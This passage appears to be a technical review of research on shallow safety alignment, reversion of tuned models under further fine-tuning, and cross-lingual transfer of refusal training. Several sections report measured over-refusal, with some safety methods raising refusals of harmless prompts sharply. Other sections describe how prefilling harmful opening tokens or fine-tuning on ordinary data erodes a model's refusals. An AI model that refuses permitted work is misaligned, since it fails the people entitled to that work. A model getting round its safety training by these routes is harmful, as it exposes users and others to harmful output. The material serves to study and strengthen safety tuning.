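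Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the KL divergence per token fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. A hundred tokens at 0.5 would add up to 50, compared with 9 for five tokens at 1.8, so most of the total change could still come after the opening. Much of that later change may be in style and formatting, which KL divergence counts along with safety.

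### How one token changes a whole response

Suppose a base model's first token begins a refusal with probability 0.10 and an answer with probability 0.90. Harmful text follows 2% of the refusal openings and 76% of the answer openings, so 68.6% of responses are harmful, the same rate as for the base Llama-2-7B. If tuning raises the probability of a refusal opening to 0.999 and changes nothing else, the share of harmful responses drops to 2.1%.

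The probability of any particular harmful answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The first factor has fallen from 0.9 to 0.001 and the later ones are unchanged, so the whole answer is 900 times less likely. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the first token of a harmful answer has probability zero but the rest would still follow with certainty if that token appeared.

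Strict conditioning would satisfy the RLHF objective better than this change does. It removes all harm with only 1.16 nats of divergence from the base model, while this change takes 2.29 nats, all at the first token. The strictly conditioned model would still begin an answer 69% of the time but would always continue it harmlessly, and about 85% of its divergence would come after the first token. The two solutions coincide only if the opening fully determines whether harm follows. Otherwise, the shallowness must come from the demonstrations, the reward, or the way training proceeds.

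### Autoregressive consistency

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* attributes shallow tuning to the base model's tendency to continue whatever response it has begun. The theory assumes that for every prompt x and response y in the tuning data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, and for every ε > 0, there is a position $t_c$ such that

$$P_{\text{pre}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

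After the first few tokens, in other words, the base model is almost certain of each next token.

A softmax that is almost certain hardly reacts to small changes in its scores. Take a choice between two tokens and shift their relative score by 1 against the favourite. A favourite at 99% falls to 97.3%, while one at 50% falls to 26.9%. Proposition 2.1 generalises this. If C limits how fast the scores can change as the parameters move, then at the start of training

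$$\big\| \nabla_\theta P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \big\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon} \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Shared parameters invalidate the vanishing-gradient argument of Lian and colleagues but are less of a problem here, because Proposition 2.1 limits how much a small parameter change from any source can alter a late token's probability.

Proposition 2.2 applies the bound to the training losses. The gradient of the SFT loss is a sum with one term for each token of the refusal, and by Proposition 2.1 the terms for late tokens are small. DPO's gradient combines two such sums, one over the tokens of the refusal and one over those of the harmful answer. The paper concludes that nearly all of the gradient comes from early tokens.

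It defines tuning as shallow if, for any tolerances $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, there are positions $t_1 \le t_2$ with

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{data}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\big) < \epsilon_1 \quad \text{for } t < t_1$$

$$\big\| P_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) - P_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \big\| < \epsilon_2 \quad \text{for } t > t_2$$

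The tuned model matches the tuning data early in the response and the base model late in it. The paper assumes the early match and proves the late one by induction in Theorem 2.1. Each gradient step slightly weakens the base model's near-certainty, which makes late positions a little easier to change at the next step, but a sufficiently small learning rate keeps the accumulated change below $\epsilon_2$.

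### How far the theory reaches

Both the assumption and the definition hold trivially for responses of finite length, since $t_c$ and $t_2$ can lie beyond the last token. The theory has content only if these positions come early, and that is a matter of measurement. On 256 harmful instructions, the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. The paper calls this a soft version of its assumption. But a choice between two tokens is *most* sensitive at 0.5, so the propositions give little protection there. (An average of 0.5 could still include many tokens of which the model is nearly certain.)

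The bound on the late tokens' combined gradient also grows with their number. With ε at 0.01 and 300 late tokens, which is realistic for a long refusal, the bound is about 43C. A single early token contributes at most 1.4C, so this bound isn't enough to establish that the early tokens dominate.

Theorem 2.1 applies only if the parameters stay very close to the base model's. If ε is 0.01 and late probabilities can change by up to 0.1, the learning-rate condition limits the total distance the parameters travel to 0.33/C. If the same C applies at the first token, the log-odds of a refusal opening can rise by at most 0.46, which would raise its probability from 10% to 15%. Raising it from 10% to 99.9% requires an increase of 9.1 in the log-odds. The theorem therefore covers successful tuning only if the scores at the first token are about twenty times as responsive to the parameters as those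 at late positions.

A better argument for SFT does without near-certainty. Averaged over many demonstrations that share a beginning, the gradient of the loss at position t is

$$-\sum_v \big( q(v) - p(v) \big)\, \nabla_\theta z_v$$

where q(v) is the share of demonstrations that continue with token v, p(v) is the model's probability for it, and $z_v$ is its score. The sum is zero if the base model continues refusals as the demonstrations do, even if it is never more than 50% sure of the next word. At the first token the mismatch is large, because nearly every demonstration refuses and the base model seldom does. Later it is probably small, as the base models' behaviour after a refusal opening suggests. This explains where the signal comes from, but parameter changes driven by the first token can still affect later ones, which fits the remaining divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues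 measured.

Both versions depend on gradient descent starting from the base model. They rely on the base model already continuing refusals well, and Theorem 2.1 extends this property only to models close to it. Neither version covers reinforcement learning that starts from an SFT model, or a long training run that ends far from its starting point.

### Other explanations for weak late signals

Bach and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They argue that gradients from late tokens are diluted because those tokens depend on longer contexts, and that parameters that matter for early tokens receive more training signal because early tokens influence every later prediction. Training then stops before the later positions have finished changing.

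This argument isn't specific to safety and would apply equally to pretraining, yet base models predict late tokens better than early ones in the measurements just described. A transformer also uses the same parameters at every position, so none are used only for the opening.

One analysis tried to locate the unfinished learning by counting base-favoured tokens, which are tokens the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. Any two different distributions contain such tokens, so their presence does not show that learning is incomplete. The counts were in fact higher at the first positions (about 45) than later (about 35), and most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The analysis compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the tuned version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may also come from pretraining.

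*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) starts from the reward instead. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm at position t equals the covariance between $h_t$ and the gradient of the log-probability of the token chosen there. If the first k tokens settle whether the response is harmful, later tokens cannot change $h_t$, so the gradient of expected harm is zero at their positions. Young calls k the harm horizon and concludes that better optimisation cannot make standard tuning deep. Unlike the theory of autoregressive consistency, this result does not depend on where training starts.

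In practice, the opening of a response does not fully determine whether the rest is harmful. When Qi and colleagues gave the tuned Llama-2-7B the first forty tokens of harmful answers, it continued harmfully in 57.0% of cases. If those tokens had determined the outcome, the figure would have been 100%, because the original answers were harmful. Young's approximate version is more realistic because it limits the gradient at a position by how much the token there typically changes the expected harm.

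The earlier example shows how the strength of this signal depends on the starting point. If we treat everything after an answer opening as one choice, the model makes the harmless choice 24% of the time. Starting from the base model, a small rise in the log-odds of that harmless choice reduces harm about two and a half times as fast as the same rise in the log-odds of a refusal opening, so reinforcement learning would at first mainly teach the model to recover after it begins to answer. Once more than about 25% of responses open with a refusal, the opening has the stronger signal. At 99% it is four times as strong, because the model rarely begins an answer from which it could recover. Reinforcement learning is therefore likely to be shallow when it starts from an SFT model that already refuses.

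Preference data may also concentrate safety tuning in the first words of a response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated the responses in preference datasets at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what remained. They found that the signal distinguishing preferred responses is often in the early tokens, so a reward model may have little to learn from the rest.

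An experiment by Bach and colleagues suggests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still has a weak safety signal after the opening of a response. While the model generated text, they lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to how much it favoured them, which exaggerates whatever tuning had changed. Among responses that had already begun to comply, harmful outcomes fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and eight of nine other benchmark scores moved by less than 1.5 points. If the tuned model had been identical to its base after the opening, there would have been nothing to exaggerate. The result conflicts with Young's appendix, which says that shared parameters can make late positions differ from the base model, but that the differences beyond the harm horizon have nothing to do with harm.

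### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to extend safety tuning beyond the first words of a response by training a model to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun, a case missing from ordinary tuning data. They started with the already tuned Llama-2-7B because Meta had not released the original tuning pipeline. They used 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. Otherwise, they started the response with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to refuse from there. To preserve its other behaviour, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

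| Harmful tokens already in the response | Harmful continuation before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The model's divergence from the base model at later tokens rose substantially. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The success of training on recovery examples fits the mismatch argument. A base model almost never breaks off a harmful answer to refuse, so each recovery example produces a strong gradient at the position where the refusal starts.

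Young derives the ideal result of such training when a developer rewards the model for beginning to recover at any position. Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution adds a constant to the log-odds of recovery. With a constant of 5, a base model's 1% chance of beginning to recover at a given position in a harmful answer rises to 60%. This is exponential reweighting applied to a single token, and it assumes that training can set each position's distribution independently. Young also notes that refusing halfway through a response is sometimes worse than finishing it with context.

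Training a model to recover from harmful text at one position in a response carries over only partly to other positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports that a Llama-2-7B chat model trained to recover at the start of a response failed to recover 22.3% of the time when harmful text appeared later. After training on recovery at random positions, the failure rate was 3.4%. The test counted any continuation without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, so some of the counted failures may have been safe.

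### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a long trace of thinking before the reply, so the first words they generate are no longer the first words the user reads. In principle, the model can notice a harmful request while writing the trace and change course.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign of this in four open models of up to about 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on the network's internal state at the first token of the trace. When comparing a request the model would refuse with one it would answer, the classifier ranked the refused request higher 84% to 95% of the time. When they cut a trace off after a fifth of its length and sampled several final responses from it, the responses were nearly always consistent in whether they refused. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained a visible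 change of stance, but most of these changes had no significant effect on the outcome.

Ri and colleagues' results suggest that a longer response does not by itself spread the safety decision over more tokens. The early predictability they found does not establish that the tuning is shallow, because a clear-cut request should lead to a predictable decision and they did not compare these models with their base versions. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible finding in six models that handle images as well as text. Inserting a short reminder to think safely within the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to make the whole output safe.

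Other work finds changes well past the opening. In several partly aligned reasoning models, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that an internal signal for refusal dropped sharply at the fixed markup tokens that close the reasoning trace. *Beyond SFT* (2025) measured uncertainty, as the entropy of the next-token distribution, at words such as "wait" and "but", where the reasoning may change direction. On unsafe prompts, average entropy at these words fell from 0.24 before safety training to 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. The change is small in absolute terms, but it occurs in the middle of the reasoning, where there would be no change if safety tuning affected only the first words.

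Newer training methods target the reasoning trace directly. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) extends recovery training to reinforcement learning. The model receives the beginning of a flawed trace, unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones, and earns a high reward only by overriding it. The model also improved on prompts without a supplied trace. Because training includes harmless requests, the model cannot earn a high reward simply by refusing more often. Many other methods do increase refusals. One that Ri and colleagues tested on Qwen3-8B cut compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%.

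In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text decides the response, and choose what that stretch contains. Their model first writes an assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision, then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision at the end of a conversation. The trained model's divergence from the original model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades during the reply. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average share of safe responses on five multi-turn conversation benchmarks from 59.9% to 90.4%. Prompting the original model to use the same format raised it only to 66.3%. In a variant where a separate model judged the replies, removing the decision line did more damage than removing the assessment. The training also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts from 10.0% to 20.4%.

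## Elasticity: the pull of pretraining when a tuned model is trained again

Developers often train a tuned model further, to teach it a new task or their own material, and it can lose some of its safe behaviour even when the new data is harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this happens because pretraining uses far more data than safety tuning, and further training pulls the model back towards the larger dataset. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

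### A language model as a compressor

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding stores each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the model's probability for that token, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. A dataset's compression rate γ is its compressed length divided by its original length, so training that lowers the prediction loss also lowers γ.

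Ji and colleagues arrange the responses in a dataset as a tree that branches at every token, and assume that a model of limited size learns only the tree's top layers. To compare datasets, they define a normalised compression rate, log M − γ, where γ is the compression rate and M is the number of leaves in the dataset's pruned tree. They describe a smaller normalised rate as better compression, but in their formula better compression lowers γ and so raises the normalised rate.

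Their theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a smaller one $D_2$ (tuning) and a small addition $D_3$ (further training). Let k be the size of $D_1$ divided by that of $D_2$, and l the size of $D_3$ divided by that of $D_2$. When k is large and l is small, the normalised rates $\bar\gamma_1$ and $\bar\gamma_2$ are said to satisfy

$$\frac{d\bar\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\bar\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

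with both derivatives positive. The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Each dataset's rate therefore changes in inverse proportion to its size.

Suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens, tuning used 100 million, and further training adds one million, so that k is 10,000. If the loss on pretraining text rises by 0.00001 bits per token, the loss on tuning text rises by about 0.1 bits per token. The total loss on a 50-token refusal then rises by five bits, which makes the refusal 32 times less likely, while a pretraining passage of the same length becomes 0.03% less likely. Multiplying each dataset's size by its change in loss per token gives the same result for both. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the stiffer spring less.

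### What the proof supports

Ji and colleagues assume in their proof that probability over the leaves of every dataset's tree follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few leaves hold much of the total. They name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory. They also assume that the datasets share the same parameters and are independent of one another.

The inverse relationship doesn't actually need the Pareto assumption. In the theory, the model before further training is the best possible compressor of $D_1$ and $D_2$ pooled together. At an optimum, a small change in the model leaves the total code length unchanged to first order, so

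$$|D_1|\,\Delta\gamma_1 + |D_2|\,\Delta\gamma_2 \approx 0$$

The change for the tuning data is therefore k times as large as the change for the pretraining data, but in the opposite direction. In the theorem, both change in the same direction because the proof drops a term as large as those it keeps. With that term restored, compression gets slightly worse for the pretraining data and slightly better for the tuning data, because $D_3$ is unrelated to both and mainly dilutes the pretraining data, which dominates the pool. If $D_3$ resembled pretraining text, compression would get worse for the tuning data instead. The effect on safety thus depends on what the new data contains, which the independence assumption leaves out.

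The theorem also fixes only the ratio between the two changes. In the proof, the change for the tuning data is roughly proportional to the size of $D_3$ divided by the size of $D_1$. In the example that fraction is one in a million, so the change is far too small to make refusals noticeably rarer.

A more basic problem is that pooling ignores the order of training. Suppose pretraining text leads to refusal 10% of the time and tuning data always does. With k at 10,000, a model fitted to the pool would refuse 10.01% of the time. Real tuned models refuse far more often because tuning comes last, so the theory does not describe the models whose safety it is meant to explain.

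### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into two effects and test them separately. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is a tuned model's tendency to return towards that distribution, and to do so faster the more it has been tuned.

To test resistance, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion on three datasets, covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety. They saved each model after each third of the training and collected its answers to new prompts. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

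This is weak evidence for a pull towards pretraining, because the backward target was an earlier stage of fine-tuning, which the later model had already passed through. The two directions also used different target answers, and the loss depends on how predictable those answers are.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones, and measured how often a classifier judged the models' continuations positive. Models trained on more positive reviews started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained distribution. They found the same pattern with a safety dataset, and when they swapped the positive and negative reviews.

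Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones rebounded more strongly. So did the versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, among those trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The second result appears to support the theory, but the proof's expression for the tuning data shrinks as the pretraining set grows and does not depend on the amount of tuning data. In the experiments, the falls were faster with more pretraining data or more tuning data. Larger or longer-trained models may simply learn more from each new example, including examples that contradict earlier tuning.

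### Reversion or forgetting

Even a correct version of the theorem would not show that a tuned model returns to its base. The theorem concerns how well the model compresses a smaller dataset, and a rare subject in the pretraining data would be as vulnerable as a safety-tuning dataset of the same size. A model can also get worse at predicting refusals without becoming more like its base.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested whether reversing fine-tuning fully erases its effects. They fine-tuned models towards a behaviour, trained them the other way until their scores matched the starting level, and then repeated the original training. Models that had spent longer on the first stage relearned the behaviour faster. This held for sentiment, safety and broad misbehaviour learned from narrow data. A model that scores the same as the base model may therefore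 still carry traces of its earlier training, including traces of misbehaviour that corrective training did not remove.

Their theory derives the change in a model's rate of safe responses during supervised fine-tuning. One part depends on the new data, and the other, which they call the rebound force, depends on the model's current output. In the simplest case, for a single token position, the rebound force is

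$$-\pi_+ \sum_i \tilde\pi_+(i)^2 \;+\; \pi_- \sum_i \tilde\pi_-(i)^2$$

Here $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe response, and $\tilde\pi_+(i)$ and $\tilde\pi_-(i)$ are the probabilities of token i given that the response is safe or unsafe. The sums are larger when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time and its unsafe responses are spread evenly over ten first tokens. The force is −0.89 if every safe response starts with the same token, but only −0.08 if the safe responses are also spread evenly over ten first tokens.

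The force arises because each training step raises the probability of the new data, which lowers the probability of the outputs that are currently most likely. The formula does not include the base model, so a model can lose recent tuning quickly even if nothing pulls it back towards its pretrained behaviour.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness by tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers, from a single fixed template to a wide range of styles. They then trained the models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Models tuned on narrower sets lost safety faster, even when compared at the same safety rate. All the models had trained on Alpaca before their safety tuning, so some of this loss may have come from quickly relearning familiar data, though that would not explain the differences between the four sets.

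### When harmless data costs safety

When a safety-tuned model is fine-tuned on harmless examples, the amount of safety it loses varies widely with the examples chosen. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted 15,000 ordinary instructions by the size of the gradient each produced in the tuned model. They then fine-tuned on 3,000 at a time, using the examples with the largest gradients, those with gradients nearest the median, or a random sample. The table gives the share of harmful outputs on AdvBench.

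| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (tuned model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Median gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The large-gradient examples were mostly classification and short factual questions, with answers averaging 11.5 tokens. The tuned models tend to give long answers, so producing short ones required a large change. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but the models learned the new tasks slightly less well.

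Bach and colleagues interpret the damage as elastic reversion because training on large gradients left models closer to their base than training on median ones did. For Llama, the KL divergence between the retrained model and its base was 0.51 nats after large gradients and 0.68 after median ones. But the model was still much closer to its tuned starting point, at 0.14 nats, and a change in answer length could also explain part of the movement. These figures are therefore compatible with partial reversion, but they do not show that reversion caused the loss of refusals.

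*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss of safety. Updating all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples raised harmful output from 6.2% to 75.4%. Examples chosen to conflict least with safety still caused substantial damage. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, harmful output was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

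Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises harmful requests but that this no longer leads it to refuse. In the fine-tuned model, a signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but a signal for compliance overtook it. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in refusal scores. But that state feeds almost directly into the choice of token, so a figure near 100% is expected and is weak evidence of where the fault arose.

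After the 100-example training, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful output back to 0%. In one version with heavier safety tuning, starting the reply with an apology cut harmful output from 59.6% to 2.1% without any further training. The apology result could reflect either a surviving safety mechanism or reversion to pretrained behavior, since base models also seldom produce harmful text after a refusal opening.

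Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are harder to explain as reversion. They fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. At least in the longer runs, fine-tuning damaged what the model had learned from the large dataset as well as the small one.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain the loss of safety by the curvature of the new task's loss surface rather than by dataset size. They assume that safety is sensitive to changes in only a few directions in weight space, and that training on an unrelated task initially moves the model in other directions. If the new task's loss surface curves in the right way, it gradually bends the path towards the sensitive directions. Movement along them then grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows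 with the square of that movement, so doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16. The result holds only near the tuned weights, and it assumes the harmful curvature, which a given task may or may not have.

### What replay preserves

Replay mixes earlier kinds of training data into later training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in sequence (writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions), with and without replay. Without replay, harmful output rose in all six task orders. Llama's rate of harmful output depended heavily on task order. After training on science questions, it was 10.4% when they came first and averaged 47.7% when they came last.

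The replay set contained 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking requests with helpful answers. The researchers either trained the model on these answers or trained it to reproduce the original tuned model's token scores on them, a form of distillation. The figures below are averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful output | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful output | Llama: harmless requests refused |
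|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With replayed answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the new tasks alone made both Mistral and Llama refuse harmful and harmless requests less often. Replayed answers reversed this but made Mistral refuse most of the difficult harmless requests. Distillation kept each model near its starting behaviour, including Mistral's high rate of harmful output and Llama's excessive caution. Scores on the new tasks were similar under every method, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss these differences.

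Five hundred replayed examples were enough to prevent the loss of safety, though that number is negligible beside a pretraining set of trillions of tokens. In these experiments, the content of the most recent training mattered much more than the amount of data behind each behaviour. The mix of replayed examples also mattered. In two task orders on Mistral, with both methods combined, making half the replayed examples harmless requests lowered refusals of difficult harmless prompts by 11 to 15 percentage points but raised harmful output by 1 to 6 points.

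## Safety tuning in one language, tested in others

Researchers can test whether safety tuning affects inputs it never covered by tuning a model in English, translating the test prompts, and comparing its responses in each language before and after tuning. This is a fairly clean test because translation changes most of a request's tokens but keeps its meaning roughly the same. If tuning affects only the kinds of input in its data, the model should respond to Czech prompts exactly as it did before. The result also matters in practice because safety training rarely happens outside English and, when it does, covers only a handful of widely used languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

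### English training, toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, were the first to show clearly that safety tuning transfers across languages. They used DPO to train multilingual and English-dominant base models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They tested the models on a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts written to elicit toxic text and available in many languages. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. The table shows the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over 17 languages.

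| Model | Before tuning | After English tuning |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

If the models had completely reverted to their pretrained behaviour outside English, the averages would have stayed almost the same. These models had no earlier safety tuning, so the first column is close to a direct measure of pretrained behaviour.

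The larger models probably improved less because of how they were trained. Li, Yong and Bach updated every weight in mGPT and the smaller BLOOM, but in the other models they trained only a set of added weights, less than 2% of the total. When they trained the smaller BLOOM both ways, it stayed more toxic with only the added weights trained.

Tuning made the text somewhat less fluent. It hardly changed the larger BLOOM's scores on three multiple-choice tests in four languages, but many of those scores were already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the tests could not have revealed much damage.

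### Neurons that several languages share

In a transformer's feed-forward layers, each neuron responds to some pattern in the text. When active, it adds a fixed vector to the network's internal state, which raises the scores of certain tokens. Li, Yong and Bach trained a simple classifier on mGPT's internal state to detect toxicity in English comments, then picked the 100 neurons whose vectors best matched what the classifier had learned. Of these, 36 were active on average while the model continued toxic English prompts.

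Several of the 36 neurons promoted words on a single theme in many languages, such as sexual terms in English, Spanish and Russian, but at least 13 had no toxic theme that the researchers could name. Lowering the activations of all 36, of the model's 196,608, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 without any tuning. After English DPO, these neurons' activations fell in every language.

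Safety tuning in English can therefore transfer to other languages by suppressing parts of the network that those languages also use. It's unclear how much of DPO's effect came from this suppression, because training also changed many other weights.

### Predicting which languages benefit

If transfer depends on shared features, it should be strongest for languages that the network represents much as it represents English. Li, Yong and Bach measured this similarity with sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts in English and the other language and checked how often a prompt could be matched to its English counterpart using the model's internal representations, averaging over the layers.

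Retrieval accuracy correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity at 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 for the smaller and larger BLOOM models, and 0.78 for Llama 2. A linear fit would therefore account for 35% to 61% of the variation in that fall across languages. In mGPT, Romance and Germanic languages had the highest retrieval accuracy and benefited most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech benefited least.

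This pattern is expected from the earlier feature-similarity example. But mGPT's pretraining data also contained the least text in those last four languages, so retrieval accuracy may partly measure the model's general ability in a language. With only 17 languages, many of them related, the correlations cannot separate the two explanations.

### Does refusal transfer too?

Continuing a toxic passage is a different task from answering a harmful request, and Li, Yong and Bach noted that earlier work had found only limited transfer of refusal training between languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested refusals in 12 European languages. They started with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that other developers had modified to remove their tendency to refuse. They trained these models using DPO on 2,889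 examples per language, each pairing a refusal with a harmful answer, and tested every model on 1,400 new harmful prompts per language.

Tuning on English alone cut the average rate of harmful answers from 59.4% to 2.5% in the 8B model and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the 70B model. The effect varied by language, as these results for the 70B model show. The last column gives each drop in log-odds, which makes it easier to compare languages with different starting rates.

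| Test language | Before tuning | After English tuning | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 76.2% | 0.2% | 7.3 |
| Polish | 88.9% | 2.1% | 5.9 |
| French | 55.1% | 0.4% | 5.8 |
| Czech | 70.1% | 3.2% | 4.3 |
| Latvian | 57.3% | 7.5% | 2.8 |
| Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 2.4 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English tuning is not enough to ensure safety in other languages. That is a fair conclusion for a developer with Slovenian users, since the tuned model still gives harmful answers to one in five of these prompts in Slovenian. But the same figures are strong evidence that the tuning transfers to other languages and that the model does not simply revert to its earlier behavior, because the rate of harmful answers fell a long way even in Slovenian.

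In the 70B model, the log-odds fell by an average of 5.3 in the five high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) other than English, and by 3.4 in the six low-resource ones. In the 8B model, the averages were closer, at 4.6 and 3.9. The 8B model's log-odds fell by only about 3.0 in German and 3.1 in French, less than in Polish or Slovenian, so a language's closeness to English is at best a rough predictor of the size of the drop.

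Safety tuning also transfers from other languages to English. Tuning the 8B model on the other eleven languages, without English, lowered its rate in English from 74.7% to 2.5%.

Tuning on Latvian alone left the rate of harmful answers in English at 35.0%, whereas tuning on English alone brought the Latvian rate down to 6.2%. This difference arises largely because tuning on Latvian was weaker even in Latvian, where it left 8.1% of answers harmful. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to with the similarity account, in which similarity between two languages is the same in both directions. Measured in log-odds, Latvian tuning improved English about two thirds as much as it improved Latvian, and English tuning improved Latvian about half as much as it improved English.

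The experiment may overstate the transfer for two reasons. The starting models had already been through instruction and safety training, so DPO may have restored an old behaviour rather than taught a new one, and transfer from a true base model might be weaker. The 8B model also often stopped answering in the user's language. After English-only tuning, the share of its replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If many of the wrong-language replies were English refusals, the model had learned to refuse in English rather than in the user's language. The 70B model almost always replied in the right language, so its results are the better test of transfer.

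### Many tuning languages and sixteen new ones

A developer can also tune a model in many languages and test it in others. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a safety dataset in 44 languages, including English, by translating templates of harmful and harmless requests and filling in the details. They trained three instruction-tuned models on it, using SFT and then DPO, and tested them on requests from a different benchmark, including requests in 16 languages absent from the safety data.

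| Model | Tuned languages, before | Tuned languages, after | New languages, before | New languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The new languages ended within 1.2 percentage points of the tuned ones. A language's family is evidently a poor substitute for measuring how a network represents it. Some of the new languages had close relatives in the training set, such as Bosnian, where Apertus went from 10.1% to 0.9% after training on Croatian and Serbian. But the model also improved from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian, which has no close relative there. Zulu improved only from 12.4% to 9.7%, even though the training set included Swahili, another Bantu language.

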